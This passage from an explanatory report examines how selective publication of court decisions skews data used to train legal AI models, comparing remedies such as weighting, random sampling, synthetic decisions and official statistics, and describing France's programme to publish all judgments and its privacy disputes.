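Hylton and Kim chose the first version because it allows cases to settle between trial and appeal, as some do. They suggest testing the competing versions against the data, and warn that researchers should start the calculation from several different values because it may have more than one apparent best answer. Simulations by other researchers indicate that the method can correct the estimated effect of race on awards even when its estimates of what drives settlement are unreliable. The method may therefore be useful for measuring a racial gap but not for describing the cases missing from the record.

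### What each remedy can restore

| Remedy | What it can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Proportions among outcomes that appear in the record | Outcomes that never appear |
| Obtaining missing decisions | Real examples, and base rates if the sample is random | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Writing synthetic decisions | Examples of outcomes that the law allows | How often, and on what evidence, officials reach them |
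| Labelling text with its source and selection rule | The information needed to tell sources apart | The missing decisions |
| Looking up official statistics | Current base rates | The facts that separate winners from losers |

Real decisions are the best replacement for a missing category, but how they are chosen matters. The Refugee Law Lab Reporter's 927 decisions granting refugee claims can't show what share of successful claims involved sexual orientation, because users could request the kinds they wanted. A random sample of 300 would estimate that share to within about six percentage points. A researcher with a limited budget for access requests should therefore ask for a random sample before interesting cases.

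A survey may help where no document exists. The US has good data on injuries to employees, who report them to claim workers' compensation, but poor data on injuries to independent contractors, who usually can't claim. Freilich thinks extending workers' compensation to contractors just to get better data would be too extreme, and proposes that labour agencies survey them instead. Similarly, researchers could ask people who settled discrimination suits how much they received.

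Synthetic decisions are cheaper, but the people who write them can only include what they already believe about the missing cases. A developer who has never seen a granted claim might invent only successful claimants who produced a document, because the stated norm mentions documents. A model trained on those decisions would learn that claimants can win, but not that 600 of them won without a document. This is probably one reason training on invented acquittals helped with similar invented cases but hardly at all with real Korean ones.

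A developer could instead begin each document with a label such as "refusal, from a tribunal that publishes 10% of refusals and 1% of grants". The model could then learn that the frequencies in the text are those of the published record. But it would have no documents labelled "all claims" from which to learn the true frequencies, so it would have to work them out from the stated rates. Labels could even encourage the shortcut that the combined Canadian data allows, because they make the source easier to recognize. They are more clearly useful in a search tool, where the assistant can show the user that the ten refusals it found came from a collection made up almost entirely of refusals.

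Official statistics are the most direct remedy for a wrong base rate. An assistant can look up the grant rate for Turkish claims when a user asks about them, and its answer will stay current without retraining. But it can still pick the wrong denominator, such as all cases instead of those that judges granted or denied. An average is also a poor guide to a particular claimant's chances. Someone without a document would be badly misled by hearing that 60% of claims succeed, since only 15% of claims like theirs do. The assistant has to combine the official rate with what published decisions show about the value of a document.

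No published study appears to have tested labels or retrieved statistics as a remedy for selective publication. In related work, changing the balance of CaseLaw's stored cases changed its decisions, but telling GPT-4o that sympathy sways real judges did not make it decide as they had. A useful test would be to ask a model about the same claims with and without the official rates, then check both its estimate of the overall rate and its predictions for individual claimants.

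### Freilich's case for changing the law

All of these remedies try to repair a record after it exists. Freilich argues that lawmakers should think about the data a rule will produce before they adopt it. Rules written for other purposes, such as those about jurisdiction or property, also determine which events leave a public record. In the US, property sales are public records but leases usually are not, so researchers have comprehensive data on foreclosures and poor data on evictions.

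Such gaps can harm people who never see the data. Freilich describes an algorithm that assessed the risk of child abuse based partly on whether parents were receiving mental health treatment. The government knew this only about parents whose treatment it paid for. The algorithm had no such information about parents who could afford private treatment, so its assessments depended partly on family income.

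Freilich calls the proposal "disclosure by design", after "privacy by design", the principle that engineers should consider privacy from the start. Lawmakers would weigh a rule's effects on information along with its other effects, look for areas where the law produces no data, and review the results as technology changes. Freilich doesn't claim that more disclosure is always better or that data should outweigh a law's main purpose. Some information, such as what jurors say in deliberations, is missing for good reasons.

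Lawmakers can't foresee every use of a record, and a duty to consider them all could become a formality. The officials who first released mugshots, for example, didn't expect websites to post them and charge people to remove them. Freilich proposes, in part, regulating harmful uses when they appear, as several US states did with the mugshot sites. The more modest proposal, that agencies state what their data leaves out, is easier to defend because it only requires them to describe what they already do.

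### France's plan to publish every judgment

France has gone much further, with a 2016 law that replaced the selective publication of court decisions with a duty to put them online free of charge. Parliament added the duty by amendment, without a prior study of its effects. Older legal databases usually held only a selection of important rulings because, according to guidelines from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights body, courts produced huge numbers of decisions, mostly on paper, and had trouble storing and publishing them all.

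Courts joined the publication programme in stages over several years. According to the timetable in the textbook *Les institutions judiciaires*, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, joined in September 2021, the civil appeal courts in April 2022, and the commercial courts at the end of 2024. By July 2025 the Cour de cassation's website, Judilibre, held about 1.3 million decisions, which anyone could download in bulk. The Ministère de la Justice report forecast that the programme would reach nearly 2 million decisions a year, with final criminal judgments due by the end of 2026.

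The collection was still lopsided in 2025. A model trained on it would have seen about 550,000 decisions from the Cour de cassation, the highest court in the system, which made up 42% of the total, but only about 225,000 from the main first-instance civil courts. The balance should improve as the lower courts add new decisions, but developers will still need to weight by court and year. The duty covers only decisions that courts give in public, so it leaves out disputes that settle without a judgment.

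Other countries restrict the record in different ways. German courts must publish decisions that are "worthy of publication", and their judges often decide which ones qualify. Spain publishes large numbers of decisions from its higher courts, and citizens can read them for free. But their format makes bulk analysis difficult, and Spain reserves usable copies for certain legal publishers, so the record is much less complete for developers than for readers.

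### Privacy, cost and the profiling of judges

French courts remove the names of the parties and other private individuals before publication. Software makes most of these removals, and staff check selected decisions. People can sometimes still be identified, because a neighbour may recognize the facts, and anyone can compare them with news reports and social media. Language models make such comparisons easier. The working group therefore proposed that courts also remove addresses, place names and some dates.

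Each removal makes the record harder to audit. French publishers can no longer use the parties' names to link a judgment to the appeal that overturned it, though the Cour de cassation has begun to supply such links. Without those links, a developer may train a model on a ruling that a higher court later rejected. Removing place names could also hide regional differences like those between the tribunal's two offices.

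Businesses also object, because insolvency rulings can reveal sale prices and contracts. Their representatives fear that foreign competitors will use AI to map French companies in detail. The working group found no case of such misuse, but almost all its members supported hiding company names. For insolvency cases, justice officials were instead considering publishing the court's orders without its reasons. That would preserve the base rate of outcomes but remove most of what a model needs to learn how courts distinguish one case from another.

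French law keeps judges' names in published decisions unless a court finds a risk to someone's safety or privacy. But it forbids anyone to reuse the names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how judges behave. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Supporters of the ban fear that such analysis would lead litigants to shop for favourable judges and make judges feel pressure to conform.

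The ban also hinders a valuable kind of audit. Rehaag's figures showed how widely grant rates vary between decision-makers in Canada, but a researcher who published similar figures for named French judges would risk prosecution. Courts could replace each name with a code, which would let auditors check whether a few strict judges wrote most of the published decisions. However, anyone with an original copy of one judgment could match the code to the judge.

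The working group wanted to go further and hide the names of judges, court staff and lawyers from the public. It had little evidence that open data caused harm. After hearing from more than 60 people, it had identified one confirmed incident, in which other holidaymakers confronted a judge about decisions they had found online. Most threats against judges arise during a trial, before any judgment is online. The group relied mainly on precaution, since nobody can withdraw a name once it has spread.

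In March 2026 the government included the idea in a criminal justice bill introduced in the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. Senators exempted lawyers, and an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, sought to put them back. Opponents wanted to delete the whole article. One of their amendments in the lower house argued that removing the names would weaken the analysis of case law and could lead to the privatization of court data. Another, *Amendement N°26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026), appealed to the public interest in open decisions.

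The opponents won on July 8, when a joint committee of both houses left the article out of its compromise, as Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien (2026) report in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire*. All three supported hiding the names but gave way because the article had no majority in the lower house.

The fear of privatization comes from the working group's proposal to let legal publishers, technology companies and researchers pay for fuller versions of decisions under contract. The group cited pressure on public finances and companies that profit from free judgments. EU law generally limits charges for public data to the extra cost of supplying it, which can include the cost of removing personal details. Even a modest fee could leave builders of open datasets with the most heavily redacted version, while companies that can pay train on a fuller one.

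A body that can't afford to publish all its records, or has good reason not to, could publish a random sample and the totals for each outcome. If a tribunal had 10,000 claims, a random sample of 1,000 decisions would give most percentages to within about three points of their true values and keep nine in ten claimants out of the published sample. Lawyers would still need the important rulings, so the tribunal would have to publish those separately and label them as selected, not random.

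A random sample can miss rare outcomes entirely. If a court acquits 5 of 10,000 defendants, a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain no acquittals about 59% of the time. The court could avoid this by publishing all five acquittals and a random tenth of the convictions. That record would overrepresent acquittals about tenfold, but if the court stated its rule, anyone could correct for this by giving each acquittal a weight of 1 and each conviction a weight of 10.
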